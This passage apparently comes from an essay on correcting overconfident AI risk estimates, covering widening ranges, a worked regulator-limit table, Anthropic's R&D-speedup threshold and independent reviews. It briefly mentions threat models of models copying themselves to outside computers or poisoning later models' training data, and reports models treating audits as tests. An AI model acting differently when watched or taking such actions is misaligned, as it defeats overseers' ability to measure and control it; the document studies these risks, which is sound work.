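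AI systems also change within months. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The company acknowledged that its evidence on the alignment of Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5 because staff had used the new model less. By contrast, it had argued in its 2025 assessment that the conclusion would also apply to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). NASA also changed the shuttle after each accident, but analysts had years to study each version.

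Some estimates of AI risk are bare opinions. When a company head gives a 25% chance of extinction, there is no fault tree in which a reviewer could look for a missing common cause, which is a good reason not to apply the lessons of WASH-1400. The controlled tests of experts still apply because they measured people's judgments directly. Most of the experts in those tests gave ranges that were too narrow.

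Finally, a range may already be so wide that widening it hardly matters, and the forecaster needs better evidence instead. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% range of 5% to 90% for the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Analysts usually widen such ranges in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so that the ends stay between 0% and 100%. Doubling the width on that scale gives a range of 0.4% to 99.2% but raises the mean by only about two percentage points.

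AI risk estimates are similar enough to past estimates in other fields to give good reason to expect that narrow ranges for AI risk are too narrow. But because they also differ, there is no particular reason to think that a widening factor derived from electron mass measurements or energy forecasts is the right size for AI risk.

### A threshold that depends on the upper end

One of Anthropic's thresholds is numerical, though it concerns an early warning sign rather than harm. It is reached if automation doubles the pace of the company's AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed up the work. METR's November estimates imply a speedup from AI of about 1.7-fold, and possibly 2.4-fold, so the best guess is below the threshold and the upper end is above it.

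METR did not attach a probability to its range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. If it is a 90% range and the errors follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 23% chance that AI's contribution exceeds two. Doubling the width of the range on that scale raises the chance to about 36%.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A company would see a warning here only if it acted on the upper end of its range rather than on its best guess. The upper end seems better for an early warning, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed one.

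### A worked comparison with a risk limit

Suppose a regulator will accept at most a one in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe per year. A developer reports a 90% range of one in a million to one in 10,000, with errors that follow a log-normal distribution. The median is one in 100,000, two powers of ten below the limit. If each end of the range is *w* powers of ten from the median, then

P(risk above limit) = 1 − Φ(1.645 × 2/*w*)

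mean = median × exp((*w* × ln 10/1.645)²/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the developer's range *w* is 1. The table shows what happens if a reviewer doubles or triples it.

| Width on a logarithmic scale | 90% range | Median | Mean | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 38,000 | 0.05% |
| Doubled | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
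| Tripled | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 130 | 14% |

Doubling the width raises the mean from about 0.000027 to 0.0005, a factor of 19. The curve in the last row is so wide that it puts a 0.3% chance on values above 100%, which are impossible for a probability. The table counts these values as 100%. Without that correction, the mean in that row would be 6.8% instead of 0.8%.

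If the regulator uses the median, the developer passes no matter how much the range is widened. If the regulator uses the mean, the developer fails once the width is multiplied by more than about 2.2. If the regulator uses the upper end, the developer is exactly at the limit when the width is doubled and fails with anything wider.

The mean is the natural choice if the limit applies to the chance of a catastrophe next year, since an assessor who is unsure of the risk should average over the possible values to get a single probability. The upper end suits a regulator who wants to be 95% sure that the risk is below the limit. The median is a poor choice because it treats a well-understood risk and a poorly understood one alike. The regulator should choose which figure to use before seeing the range, because otherwise the developer can argue for whichever one falls below the limit.

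The result depends just as much on where the widening factor comes from. The rule for physical measurements multiplies a 90% range by 1.9, which would put the upper end at about one in 1,260, just inside the limit. The rule for social and economic forecasts multiplies it by 3.8, which would put the upper end at about one in 16, far outside the limit. Nobody has shown which group AI risk estimates belong to, so a regulator who relied on either factor would be deciding by assumption whether the risk is within the limit.

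Widening the range also doesn't correct a biased median. If the developer's range had the right width but its median was ten times too low, the chance of exceeding the limit would be 5%, the same as if the median was right but the range was half as wide as it should be. A reviewer who saw only the developer's numbers could not tell which error had occurred.

### Ceilings, floors and disagreement

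Assessors can make some corrections without knowing how overconfident they are, such as removing hard ceilings like the maximum magnitudes in Japan's hazard maps. A test that current AI models nearly always pass also imposes a ceiling, because a better model cannot score much higher. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Assessors should treat results from such tests as a minimum and leave the top of the capability range open.

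A list of dangers can have the same effect. Anthropic's misalignment assessment covers eight ways in which a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of later models, and argues that this list is sufficient. Mowshowitz disputes this because having an answer to the eight dangers assessors thought of is weak evidence about the dangers they missed. Assessors should therefore assign a separate probability to unlisted dangers. They should also have to justify that probability, perhaps from how many past incidents were of a type nobody had listed, because they could otherwise evade the correction by choosing a tiny figure.

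A risk floor to allow for flawed analysis is well supported in principle, because a very low estimate cannot be more reliable than the argument behind it. Anthropic's decision to rate the risk "low" when its arguments suggested "very low" works in a similar way. In the numerical example, if there is a 10% chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and the yearly risk in that case is 1%, this adds one in 1,000, equal to the whole limit. A 1% chance of a serious flaw would add one in 10,000, still nearly four times the developer's original mean.

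The floor is the easiest correction to manipulate because both of its numbers, the chance that an analysis is flawed and the risk if it is, are guesses. Data on past reversals could eventually replace the first guess. Anthropic retroactively changed one of its four ratings in August, but one case in four is compatible with a very wide range of error rates. The second number would remain a judgment, so a regulator should ask how low it must be for the developer to pass, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC.

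Publishing disagreement takes little effort and would have helped at NASA, where the official figure did not show that other estimates were up to 1,000 times as high. Anthropic writes that its staff have no consensus on how likely the harms from automated research are. It could publish each person's range anonymously, alongside a combined distribution, and MIT FutureTech could do the same for its experts' points. Readers could then see whether a low average reflects agreement or a few high estimates among many low ones. A developer could still influence the result by choosing whom to ask, so it should also report how it chose the participants.

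### Scoring experts on AI questions

Most panels of professionals include a few members whose ranges are much better than the others', and only calibration questions can identify them. There are plenty of suitable questions about AI. For example, Anthropic's CoBench test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff once solved. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, an unreleased model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Staff could give a 90% range for each new model's score before running the test. They could also have given one for the number of break-ins they would find in the 481 million transcripts.

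There is already some reason to doubt the judgment of Anthropic's technical staff. In a survey, they estimated on average that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. METR suspects this estimate was too high, though it did not measure the effect itself.

An expert can cheat on a score based only on coverage by giving nine extremely wide ranges and one that is certain to miss, which produces exactly 90% coverage. Outsiders should therefore choose the questions and also score the width of the ranges. Even a good score earned honestly should not exempt an expert's range from the other corrections, because predicting a test result is quite different from predicting whether a model will cause a catastrophe. In the largest forecasting tournament, short-run accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-run risk.

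### Data for an AI widening factor

A widening factor for AI would have to come from ranges that assessors recorded, with a stated probability, before they knew the outcomes. The ranges should estimate quantities close to those in a risk assessment, such as the rate of unsanctioned actions in a new setting, the share of attacks that monitoring misses or the number of incidents in the next six months. Someone other than the developer should keep the record of ranges and outcomes, since a developer that could drop its worst errors would get too small a factor.

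The list would also have to be fairly long. Suppose assessors' 90% ranges contain 70% of the true values. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the ranges should be about 1.6 times as wide. If the 70% figure came from only 20 ranges, the 90% uncertainty range for that factor would be about 1.1 to 2.3. With 100 ranges, it would be about 1.4 to 1.9. Ranges about the same model are likely to share errors, so they would count for less than the same number of ranges about different models.

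If errors in AI forecasts have heavy tails, as errors in physical measurements do, this factor would work for ordinary quantities but not for catastrophes. We would learn little from even 100 AI forecasts about errors that occur in only one forecast in 1,000.

The data may also be biased if models behave differently when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. If models behave better in tests, measured failure rates will be too low, and an adjustment factor based on the same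 tests will not correct them. To correct them, researchers would have to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use.

### Independent review

Outside reviewers can find structural faults in a risk assessment without waiting for an accident, as they did with WASH-1400. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this rating. METR was criticising the argument for the rating, which could still be correct.

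The value of a review depends on what reviewers can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For METR's November review of automated research, Anthropic shared extensive private data and could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on redacted material.

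If a developer can veto the publication of reviews, readers cannot know whether it has suppressed any, even if it never has, so they cannot work out how often reviewers disagree with it. A developer could also choose sympathetic reviewers or ask them to examine only its strongest arguments. A regulator could prevent these problems by appointing the reviewers itself, giving them the data behind the estimate and publishing their own risk range next to the developer's.
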